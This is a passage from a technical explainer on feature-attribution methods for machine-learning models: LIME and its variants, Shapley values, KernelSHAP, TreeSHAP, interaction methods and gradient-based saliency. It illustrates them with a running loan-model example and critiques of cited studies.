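In the running example, credit history scores 0.013 higher than income at the default width. The standard error of that difference is about 0.005 with 5,000 samples, so income or debt ranks above credit history in fewer than one run in 100. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.011, and one of the two ranks above it in roughly one run in five. The noise is small compared with the scores, but it can still change the order of two close scores.

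In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured sampling noise on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They explained each prediction ten times with different random seeds and compared the top 20 superpixels from each run. At a kernel width of 0.25, the average Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs typically shared 11 or 12 of their top 20. Two random selections of 20 from 60 superpixels would have an index of about 0.2.

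### Kernel width

The width matters when features interact. In the loan model, it determines whether income or credit history ranks first. If the formula also subtracted 0.3·x1, the width would determine the sign of income's score as well. The score would be 0.5p − 0.3, where p is the weighted share of samples in which a feature is present, and it would be positive at widths below 1.11 and negative above.

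Changing the width can also flip the sign of a score when LIME explains a trained model. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a prediction about a wine at many widths and found that one column's score changed sign. In an experiment by Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The width would therefore determine whether a user concluded that the word raised or lowered the prediction.

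In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found that some kernel widths could make LIME's explanation omit a column that a linear model used. Their analysis measured distance between the actual values. By default, LIME's software measures it between on/off vectors, and the width then has no such effect on linear models.

Very small widths can instead shrink the scores towards 0, as they did in Garreau and von Luxburg's wine experiment. They attribute this to their general formula, but the ridge penalty is a likelier cause, because their formula for linear models doesn't contain the width. At a width of 0.1, a loan sample with one missing feature has a weight of about 10⁻²², so even a small penalty outweighs it and pushes the scores towards 0.

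Researchers have not agreed on which width to use. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and find the default for tables satisfactory, but Mardaoui and Garreau find the default for text unsatisfactory in many respects and know of no principled way to choose another. Large widths give steadier scores, but they weight all samples almost equally, so the explanation describes the model's average behaviour on heavily altered inputs more than its behaviour near the original.

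### The choice of parts

The number of bins can matter more than the width. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the model is linear with a coefficient of 1 for that column. The score of a value of 0.1 depends on the bins as follows:

| | Four bins | Five bins |
|---|---|---|
| Bin means | −7.5, −2.5, 2.5, 7.5 | −8, −4, 0, 4, 8 |
| Mean of the bin containing 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
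| Average of the other means | −0.83 | 0 |
| Score | 3.33 | 0 |

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a ten-column linear model. Changing from four bins to five reduced all ten scores to nearly 0, although the model and input stayed the same. With four bins, a small change in a value near a bin boundary can also change its score sharply. A value of −0.1 falls in the next bin and scores −3.33, although the model's output differs by only 0.2. Random sampling does not cause this kind of instability, so every rerun would reproduce it.

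For text, the user can have LIME score each distinct word or each position. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever "good" appears at least once, and a long review contains it ten times. At a very large kernel width, LIME gives the word a score of 1. If it scores the ten positions separately, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply about 0.05 for each, because deleting one occurrence rarely changes the output. The ten scores add up to less than half the score for the whole word, and a reader might conclude that "good" hardly matters.

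For images, LIME's explanation depends on the boundaries between superpixels. With Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, a superpixel's score halves if even a tiny part of the shape extends into a second superpixel.

### GLIME and other repairs

Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability on images mainly to tiny sample weights. In their formula, a sample's weight falls as more superpixels are missing. At a kernel width of 0.25, a sample with one missing superpixel has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a sample with 10 of 20 missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Nearly all samples then have almost no effect on the fit, so the ridge penalty dominates and pushes the scores close to 0.

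GLIME builds LIME's weights into the sampling, so the software doesn't waste queries on samples that barely count. In the version called GLIME-Binomial, the software keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width, and gives every sample the same weight. In the loan model, the equivalent would be to keep each of the applicant's features with that probability, which is 0.57 at the default width, and fit an unweighted regression. With enough samples, the scores converge to the same values as LIME's.

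In the ImageNet experiment, at a kernel width of 0.25, GLIME gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples. Its R² was also higher than LIME's, which was close to 0. These results should be read with some caution because LIME's package uses cosine distance for images by default, which gives a half-masked image a weight of about 0.5, not 10⁻⁷⁰. If the experiment used the distance in Tan and colleagues' formula instead, it tested a kernel that reduces the weight of masked images much more than the default does.

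The GLIME-Binomial formula also keeps each superpixel with a probability of 99.99999% at this width. For an image with 60 superpixels, the chance that any of 400 samples differs from the original is below 1%. If the software followed the formula exactly, the runs may have agreed because they contained almost no information. The comparison at larger widths is more useful. LIME became more stable there too, but GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples.

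Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of switching parts off. It needs no replacement colour, and its samples stay closer to the original. However, it measures how the model responds to slight noise in a patch, which may differ greatly from how it responds to losing the patch.

Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5, with ten participants in each of two tests. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanations matched their own intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against LIME's 2.96. For incorrect predictions, they rated how much the explanations helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against LIME's 2.33. These ratings measure how plausible and useful people found the explanations, not how faithful the explanations were to the model.

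Other fixes keep random sampling but control the noise. S-LIME, from 2021, uses a statistical test to decide how many samples it needs. According to Tan and colleagues, this makes explanations more stable but takes much more computing time. The loan model shows why computing time can rise so steeply. At the default width of 1.30, about 1,900 samples are enough to limit the chance of income ranking above credit history to 5%. At a width of 1.15, where the two scores are closer, the same certainty takes about 30,000 samples. At 1.11 the scores are equal, so no number of samples can establish which feature ranks higher.

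BayLIME, also from 2021, fits the surrogate by Bayesian regression, which combines the samples with prior assumptions about the scores. Strong assumptions make the runs agree more, even when the assumptions are wrong. DLIME removes the randomness by using groups of similar training examples instead of random samples, but Tan and colleagues warn that the result may approximate the model poorly near the input. None of these three methods provides a way to choose the width or the parts.

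### Replacing deleted words with fluent text

Deleting words causes another problem for language models, which are trained on ordinary sentences. Their output for a fragment such as "movie bad" may be a poor guide to how they handle a complete review. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a large language model to fill the gaps with fluent text.

LIME-LLM chooses which words to keep and which to mask. For each pattern of masked words, the writing model must produce one new sentence that leaves the kept words unchanged. It is instructed to preserve the classifier's predicted label in half the sentences and to push the prediction towards a different label in the rest. In that second half, it must not use synonyms for important masked words. Otherwise it might replace "terrible" with "poor", which is fluent but doesn't change the label. LIME-LLM then fits a linear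 surrogate as LIME does, but the weights also reflect how similar the sentences are in meaning.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018. They used 50 correctly classified texts from each of three data sets, which covered film reviews, ungrammatical sentences and hateful or offensive posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 sentences for each text. The researchers then measured how well each method's scores separated the words that human annotators had marked as important from the other words. They used ROC-AUC, for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance level.

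| | Film reviews | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.598 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrasing) | 0.439 | 0.391 |
| LIME (calculated from the reported gains) | about 0.51 | about 0.25 |

The paper reports gains over LIME of 34% on film reviews, 87% on hateful or offensive posts and 135% on ungrammatical sentences. These percentages are large partly because LIME scored so low. Its score of 0.25 on ungrammatical sentences is far below chance, which suggests that its ranking was informative but reversed. Flipping the ranking would give a score of about 0.75, higher than LIME-LLM's.

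The kernel width may also have put LIME at a disadvantage. Mihaila and colleagues give its default as 0.75, but the text package's default is 25 in the software's units, or 0.25 on the scale used here. If they used 0.75 in the software's units, a sample with only 10% of its words removed would have had a weight of about 10⁻¹⁰, and the ridge penalty would have dominated the fit. If they used 0.75 on the scale used here, this problem would not have arisen.

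Agreement with human annotators measures plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues describe their results as improved fidelity. A classifier can label a review correctly because of a word that no annotator would consider relevant, and an explainer that revealed this would score lower on the test.

Fluent replacements also bring the writing model's assumptions into the explanation. When the writing model replaces "terrible" with "wonderful" because its instructions call for a positive review, the score for "terrible" partly depends on which words that model uses to make a review positive. The value function that filled in low debt for anyone with a steady income caused the same problem in the loan model. LIME-LLM also prioritizes masking words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. This could make it less likely to reveal that a classifier relies on something unexpected,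 like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup experiment.

Mihaila and colleagues make a related objection to LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely. A paraphrase can change the vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so the surrogate can't separate their effects on the prediction. Keeping the unmasked words fixed reduces this problem, but two masked words may still change in a coordinated way. With only 20 samples, a 25-word sentence has more scores to estimate than samples, so the result depends heavily on the regression penalty.

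### Explaining generated answers

A language model that writes an answer has no single class probability for LIME to approximate. One solution is to fix the answer and measure how likely the model is to produce it when parts of the input are removed. ContextCite, a method from 2024, does this with the sentences of the source material and fits a sparse linear model, in which most sentences get a score of zero. Removing whole sentences leaves the remaining ones grammatical, and there are far fewer sentences than words to score. But the result can't show which word within a sentence mattered, and if two sentences state the same fact, removing only one may have little effect.

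RoPE-LIME, from February 2026, also keeps the answer fixed but scores it with a smaller open model. This helps when the original model is expensive to query or its provider doesn't reveal probabilities. However, the scores reflect the smaller model's behaviour, so they explain the original only as far as the two models respond to the input in the same way.

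## Removing features: occlusion, random masks and Shapley values

LIME removes many features at once and fits a formula to the results. Other explainers score a feature directly by comparing the model's output with and without it.

Occlusion, the simplest of these methods, removes one feature at a time and records the drop in the output. It needs one model call per feature and one for the original input, so a 200-word review takes 201 calls. On the running example, the drops of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 add up to 1.3 instead of 0.8, because occlusion counts the joint effect of income and debt twice.

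Occlusion can also give too little credit. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough for the model to call it positive. Deleting only one of them doesn't change the prediction, so both words score 0.

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018 for image classifiers, hides many parts of the input at once. It multiplies the image by each of thousands of random masks and records the model's output each time. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each one. RISE makes each mask by enlarging and smoothing a coarse random grid, so the mask hides soft-edged areas instead of scattered pixels.

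If we apply the same idea to the loan model and keep each feature with probability one half, income and debt each score 0.5 and credit history scores 0.525. An unused savings column would score 0.375, the average output over all masks, so a RISE score is meaningful only relative to the others. Subtracting the average output when the feature is hidden gives savings a score of 0, income and debt 0.25 each, and credit history 0.3. This difference is the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory.

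### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, it starts from the baseline and adds the features one at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in output when it joins, which depends on the features already present. The Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders. The loan model has six:

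| Order of joining | Income | Low debt | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, history | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Income, history, debt | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Debt, income, history | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Debt, history, income | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| History, income, debt | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| History, debt, income | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

Each row adds up to 0.8, so the averages do too. Credit history now ranks first, whereas occlusion put it last.

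Many orders place the same features before a given one, so the average can also run over subsets:

φi = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain feature i. The value function v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each one-feature subset and 1/3 for the two-feature subset. Income adds 0.5 only when low debt is present, so its score is 0.5 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 0.25.

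The Banzhaf value gives all four subsets a weight of 1/4 instead. The two rules give the same results for the loan model because none of its interactions involves more than two features. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and the Banzhaf values add up to only 0.75.

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule has certain desirable properties. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, used three:

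- Local accuracy: this is another name for completeness.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input scores 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score doesn't fall.

They showed that, for a given way of representing absent features, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy all three properties. LIME generally fails local accuracy, as it did on the loan model.

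Other presentations use a different list, including symmetry (features that play the same role get the same score) and linearity (a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model).

### KernelSHAP

The exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features. Twenty features have about a million subsets and thirty have more than a billion. KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee's paper, estimates the scores from a sample of subsets. Like LIME, it fits a linear formula to vectors of ones and zeros by weighted least squares. The weight of a vector with k of its M features present is

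π(k) = (M − 1)/[(M choose k)·k·(M − k)]

where "M choose k" is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With these weights, the regression over all subsets returns exactly the Shapley values.

LIME's kernel gives less weight to a sample the further it is from the input. KernelSHAP's weights are the same for k features present as for k features absent, and they are lowest in the middle. For a table with ten columns, they compare with LIME's default weights as follows:

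| Features absent | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.0014 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.41 | Infinite |

The infinite weights force the formula to match the model exactly at the original input and at the baseline, which guarantees completeness. In practice, the software imposes these two conditions directly and fits the formula to the remaining subsets. KernelSHAP has no kernel width to choose, and its exact form has no penalty on the coefficients and no limit on their number.

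In the loan model, the other six subsets each have a weight of 1/3. The regression therefore gives the three scores that add up to 0.8 and minimize the squared error on those six subsets: 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3.

KernelSHAP's fit gives the baseline and the original input equal weight, so it isn't local in LIME's sense. Its scores divide the difference between the model's outputs on those two inputs among the features, rather than describing how the model behaves close to the original input.

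*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) points out that software can apply the kernel in two equivalent ways. It can draw subsets uniformly and weight them in the regression, or draw them in proportion to their weights and fit an unweighted regression. GLIME changes LIME from the first approach to the second.

### Sampling error and TreeSHAP

The older way to estimate Shapley values is to average each feature's contribution over random orders. In the loan model, each order gives 0.5 to either income or debt and nothing to the other. After 100 orders, income's score has a standard error of 0.025, and either income or debt ranks above credit history in 3% to 4% of runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders. But the scores add up to 0.8 in every run, so completeness doesn't show that a sampled attribution is accurate.

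Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with this approach on two decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times. One tree used all 10 of its features, and the other used 3 of 100. KernelSHAP, with a penalty added to the regression, was more accurate for the same number of model calls. An earlier version of the work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), notes that sampling orders works well for small or nearly linear models. Regression has the greatest advantage when the model is strongly non-linear.

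A third approach reuses each model call in the estimate for every feature. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, analysed its error when all subset sizes are equally likely. Their upper bound on the variance is inversely proportional to the number of calls and grows with the logarithm of the number of features. It also grows with the square of the model's largest output, so adding a large constant to every prediction can make the estimates noisier, even though the true Shapley values stay the same.

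TreeSHAP avoids this sampling for models built from decision trees. It is fast because every input to a tree ends at exactly one leaf, which determines the output. Suppose we compare an applicant with one baseline row. A mixture of the two reaches a particular leaf only if it takes certain features from the applicant and certain others from the baseline, and the remaining features don't matter. Thies and colleagues, who extend the method to interactions, show that a leaf's share of each score depends only on the leaf's value and on how many features must come from each row. A short formula can therefore replace the search through subsets. If a leaf adds 0.5 and requires only the applicant's income and debt, each gets 0.25. TreeSHAP adds up these shares over all leaves and trees, so its running time grows with the size of the model and not with the number of subsets.

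### What "absent" means

The Shapley formula needs a value for v(S), but most models can't run with some of their inputs missing. The running example fills the gaps from a single baseline. The two main alternatives average over data:

- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(xS, Xrest)]. The absent features take values from the data, whatever the values of the present ones.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]. The absent features take only values that occur together with the present ones.

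Here xS is the input's values for the features in S, Xrest is the other features, and E is an average over the data. If the software copies the absent features together from the same row, the marginal version preserves the correlations among them and loses only their correlations with the present features.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small case to show the difference. The model is f = x1, and in the data x2 is always a copy of x1. The values 0 and 1 are equally likely. For the input x1 = x2 = 1, the value functions are:

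| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. When x2 is known to be 1, the conditional version treats x1 as 1 too. Under the marginal version, x1 scores 0.5 and x2 scores 0. Under the conditional version, x2 adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so each feature scores 0.25. Both sets of scores add up to 0.5, the prediction minus the average prediction.

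Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal one, assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should be defined with the marginal version, because a feature that the model ignores should score 0, and the conditional version gives x2 a nonzero score.

The feature x2 gets a nonzero Shapley value even though the model f never uses it, because the conditional value function v changes when x2 is added. Janzing and colleagues explain that the Shapley value's guarantee of 0 for a feature that contributes nothing applies to v, not to f.

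Their main argument is causal. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Income and debt may influence each other in the world, but inside the program the entered numbers are the only causes of the output. To measure the effect of one entered number, we set it and leave the others at their usual distribution, which is what the marginal version does. We don't need to know how income affects debt. Janzing and colleagues therefore warned researchers against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version. They note that SHAP's explainer for trees had already switched to the marginal one.

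The main objection to the marginal version is that it uses unrealistic inputs. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, write that filling in values this way makes sense only if the features are uncorrelated. In the copy example, the software has to evaluate the model at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which never occur together.

That is harmless for f = x1, but it can matter a lot for a trained model. The model g = 11·x1 − 10·x2 makes the same prediction as f for every row in the data, because x1 and x2 are always equal. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's score as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. The marginal scores for g are therefore 5.5 and −5, compared with 0.5 and 0 for f, while the conditional scores are 0.25 for each feature in both models. The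 two models fit the training data equally well, so which one a developer gets may depend on details of the training procedure.

A supporter of the marginal version can reply that f and g are different programs. Given a faulty record with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, g would output 11 and f would output 1, which a developer would want to know. A critic can answer that the explanation is supposed to be about this applicant, whose record isn't faulty.

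Which version is better depends on the question. US lenders must give reasons based on what the model used, and the conditional version could name a column that the model never used. But suppose x2 is race, a protected characteristic, and x1 is a perfect proxy for it. The marginal version gives race a score of 0 because the formula doesn't use it, even though the decisions divide applicants exactly by race. The conditional version gives race half the credit, which would alert an auditor to the problem.

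The conditional version is also harder to compute. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and the software must estimate how the absent features depend on the present ones for nearly every subset. Errors in those estimates affect the scores.

Salih and colleagues support their warning with health records of 1,500 people from the UK Biobank. They trained four types of model to detect past heart attacks from ten variables and ranked the variables by SHAP. The models had similar accuracy and agreed on the top three variables, but not on the rest. Body mass index came last in two models, third in another and seventh in the fourth. Salih and colleagues treat this disagreement as a weakness of SHAP, but the rankings could equally be a correct description of four models that reached similar accuracy using the variables differently, which is possible when variables are correlated. They also object that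 SHAP can give a low score to a variable strongly associated with the disease, but this is a fault only if the user wants to learn about the disease and not about the model.

### Absent words in a prompt

Language models make the conditional version more practical because they already estimate which words are likely in a given context. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates for a form of occlusion. To score a prompt token, it compares the probability of the model's response given the original prompt with the average probability of the same response over every vocabulary token that could fill that position, weighted by how likely the model considers each token given the rest of the prompt. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

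Suppose the response has a probability of 0.6 with the original word and 0.2 with any replacement. If the rest of the prompt makes the original word 90% likely, the average probability is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the score is ln(0.6/0.56), or about 0.07. If the original word is only 10% likely, the average is 0.24 and the score is about 0.92. Replacing the word has the same effect in both cases, but a predictable word gets a low score because the rest of the prompt already implies it. As with x2 in the copy example, the score partly reflects what the other features reveal.

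This method needs the model's token probabilities but no mask token or baseline. The probabilities are easy to get when the model runs locally, but a company's interface doesn't always provide them. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight models but only seven prompts.

### Do the axioms settle the matter?

The uniqueness theorem gives a single attribution only for a particular choice of the value function v. Sundararajan and Najmi made this point in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020), which compares several ways of applying the Shapley formula to the same model.

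In the loan model, credit history ranked first with the all-zero baseline, but marginal Shapley values can rank low debt first. Suppose half of all applicants have a steady income, one in five has low debt, half have a long credit history, and the three are independent. The average prediction is then 0.3, which leaves 0.6 to divide among the features instead of 0.8. The marginal Shapley values are 0.15 for income, 0.30 for low debt and 0.15 for credit history. Low debt ranks first because it is rare. Both attributions satisfy the axioms for their own value function.

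Sundararajan and Najmi also argued that averaging over data can violate symmetry, according to Janzing and colleagues. In their example, the model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. If the first feature is 2 for 90% of people and the second is 2 for only 10%, then at the input (2, 2) the first scores 0.1 and the second scores 0.9, although swapping the two features' values would never change the model's output. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is reasonable, since the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average. With a single baseline of (1, 1), each feature would score 1, but the user would have to justify that baseline.

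*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) goes further. It argues that fixing the mathematical problems introduces others, such as the need for causal reasoning, and that Shapley values don't suit the purposes for which people want explanations. The loan model illustrates the second concern, since income's score of 0.25 is a share of a joint result, not the effect of changing income. Averaging over orders of joining makes sense for dividing money among partners, but a loan applicant doesn't acquire her features in a random order.

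Lundberg and Lee's experiments with crowd workers provide some evidence on the other side. In one, 52 people divided a $5 prize among three men. The prize depended on the highest number of questions any of the men had answered correctly, and they had answered five, four and none. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Occlusion would give $1, $0 and $0, because without the first man the prize would still be $4. In the other experiment, 30 people explained a sickness score that was 5 with one of two symptoms and 2 with both. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the alternatives, which included LIME.

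These experiments show that people find the Shapley division natural when asked to share out credit. Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by a person who understands the model, so the experiments test plausibility. The participants didn't have to use the scores to predict what the model would do or decide what to change.

### Interactions and long prompts

One response to these criticisms is to score groups of features as well as single ones. The interaction between two features is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. For income and debt, that is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5, and it is also 0.5 when credit history is present. Adding this term gives 0.1 + 0.3·z3 + 0.5·z1·z2, which reproduces the whole table. For the review with "superb" and "brilliant", the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is negative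 because the words are redundant.

Groups of features are hard to score because there are so many of them. A prompt with 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Random sampling also works less well for groups than for single features. In Thies and colleagues' bound, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the variance by about 3 for single features but by 100 for pairs.

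*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on most groups of words having almost no effect. It uses a Fourier transform to rewrite the outputs for all possible masks as a sum of terms, each of which depends on whether the number of missing words in a particular group is odd or even. The loan model needs only five of its eight possible terms, and for long texts the share is far smaller. SPEX designs its masks with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so that the pattern of changes in the output reveals which groups matter. It can handle about 1,000 features, whereas earlier interaction methods were limited to around 20.

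One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-feature methods give positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX finds that the two work together. In another, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but a single prompt can't confirm it.

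The SPEX paper tests its method by using the SPEX formula to predict the model's output for 10,000 random masks of each input. It reports results up to 20% better than those of single-feature methods on film reviews and two question-answering data sets. The main drawback is the number of model calls, about 20,000 for 100 features.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of calls to about a tenth. Its authors noticed that when a group of words has a large Fourier term, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. The loan model, for example, has terms for income, for debt and for the pair. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs for random masks and reads the interactions from the trees. In tests on film reviews and image captions, about 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full set.

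ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than Lasso, the best single-feature method in the comparison. The budgets Butler and colleagues tested work out to roughly 1,300 to 5,300 calls for 100 features. At the largest budget, a 512-word review would take about 37,000 calls. Butler and colleagues warn that the trees do worse when a large interaction has no smaller ones inside it, and that people find interactions harder to read than single scores.

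They also report that SHAP did worse on this test than always predicting the average output. Shapley values aren't meant to predict outputs for random masks, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. In the loan model, SHAP and the best linear formula have the same three scores, but SHAP must start from the baseline of 0.1, while the best formula starts from −0.025. That difference alone lowers R² from 0.77 to 0.55. The test also favours methods that describe heavily masked text well, because random masks remove about half the words. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a method accurately describes how the model behaves on the original prompt.

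Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP, from May 2026, also fits trees to the masked outputs, but it computes Shapley interactions directly from the leaves. It can correct the result by sampling the differences between the trees and the model. On 54 data sets, it came closer to the exact interaction scores than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the tabular models were tree ensembles, which might favour a method based on trees, but ProxySHAP was also more accurate on other kinds of model, including language models. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. In a test on 200 pairs of images and captions, each with about 60 to 72 features, the correction made the calculation ten times slower without improving the result.

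A language model that samples its words may respond differently to the same prompt, so v(S) is noisy. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares several remedies. Reusing the first response for each subset preserves the Shapley axioms and saves time, but one unusual response can affect the scores. Averaging several responses per subset gives steadier scores but requires more model calls. Considering only the features inside a sliding window is faster, but the axioms hold only approximately.

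## Gradients, backpropagated relevance and class activation maps

LIME, occlusion and Shapley estimators need only a model's outputs, but often hundreds or thousands of them. Another family of explainers uses the model's internal weights. Most of these methods need a single backward pass, the calculation that developers also use in training to find how each weight affects the output. Explaining a long prompt then takes about as much computation as a few ordinary model calls, instead of one call per word.

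The simplest of these explainers is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. To apply it to the loan model, we must let the three features take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient is then 0.5·x2 for income, 0.5·x1 for low debt and 0.3 for credit history, so the applicant's scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. These are also the occlusion scores, because the output falls at a constant rate as any one feature goes from 1 to 0. For an image classifier, the gradients form a saliency map, which shows how strongly the output responds to each pixel.

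### Saturation

The gradient can be close to zero for a feature that made all the difference. Many classifiers end in a sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability and flattens out at both ends. Suppose that a model has one feature and computes σ(10x − 5):

| x | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.07 |

Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.987, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.07. The output is saturated there, meaning it is near its maximum and further increases in x barely change it.

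Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed an axiom called sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient violates this axiom for the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline x = 0.

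A user can avoid the flat ends of a final sigmoid by explaining its input, the logit. In the example, the logit is 10x − 5, so its gradient is 10 everywhere. But units inside the network can saturate too. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the small network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), which outputs 1 if either input is 1. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are 0. Occlusion also gives both inputs a score of 0, as it did for the words "superb" and "brilliant" in the review.

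### Gradient times input and SmoothGrad

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, just as analysts of linear models often multiply each coefficient by the value it applies to. The applicant's scores stay at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 because all her features equal 1. For someone with no credit history, that feature's gradient is still 0.3, but its gradient times input is 0. The gradient describes the effect of a small change in the feature, whereas gradient times input estimates the feature's contribution compared with a baseline of zero, which the user never chose.

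The method still has the saturation problem and adds one with thresholds. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the threshold problem with the function max(0, x − 10). Just below x = 10, the score is 0. Just above it, the score jumps to slightly more than 10, although the output has barely moved from 0.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, is meant to reduce the speckling often seen in saliency maps, which occurs because a deep network's gradient can change erratically between almost identical inputs. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. In the loan model, the noise cancels out and the scores don't change. In the sigmoid example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the score at x = 1 from 0.07 to only about 0.1, because few of the copies reach the steep part of the curve.

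Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found in *AttnLRP* that smoothing gradients with SmoothGrad didn't make them reliable for large language models. They ranked the tokens in texts given to LLaMa 2, an open model from 2023, and removed them in that order. In one of two tests, SmoothGrad's ranking did worse than a random one.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues addressed saturation by averaging the gradient over the whole route from a baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, scores feature i as

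(xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂xi dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from baseline to input. In the sigmoid example, this average includes the steep middle of the curve and equals 0.987, the full change in the output.

Every point on the line from the all-zero baseline to the loan applicant has the form (α, α, α). The gradients are 0.5α, 0.5α and 0.3, and their averages along the line are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness for any model whose output changes continuously and has a gradient almost everywhere.

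Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Using Sundararajan and colleagues' formula, the loan scores total 0.85 with 10 points and 0.81 with 50, instead of 0.8. They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to compare the total with the actual difference in output and add points if the two don't match.

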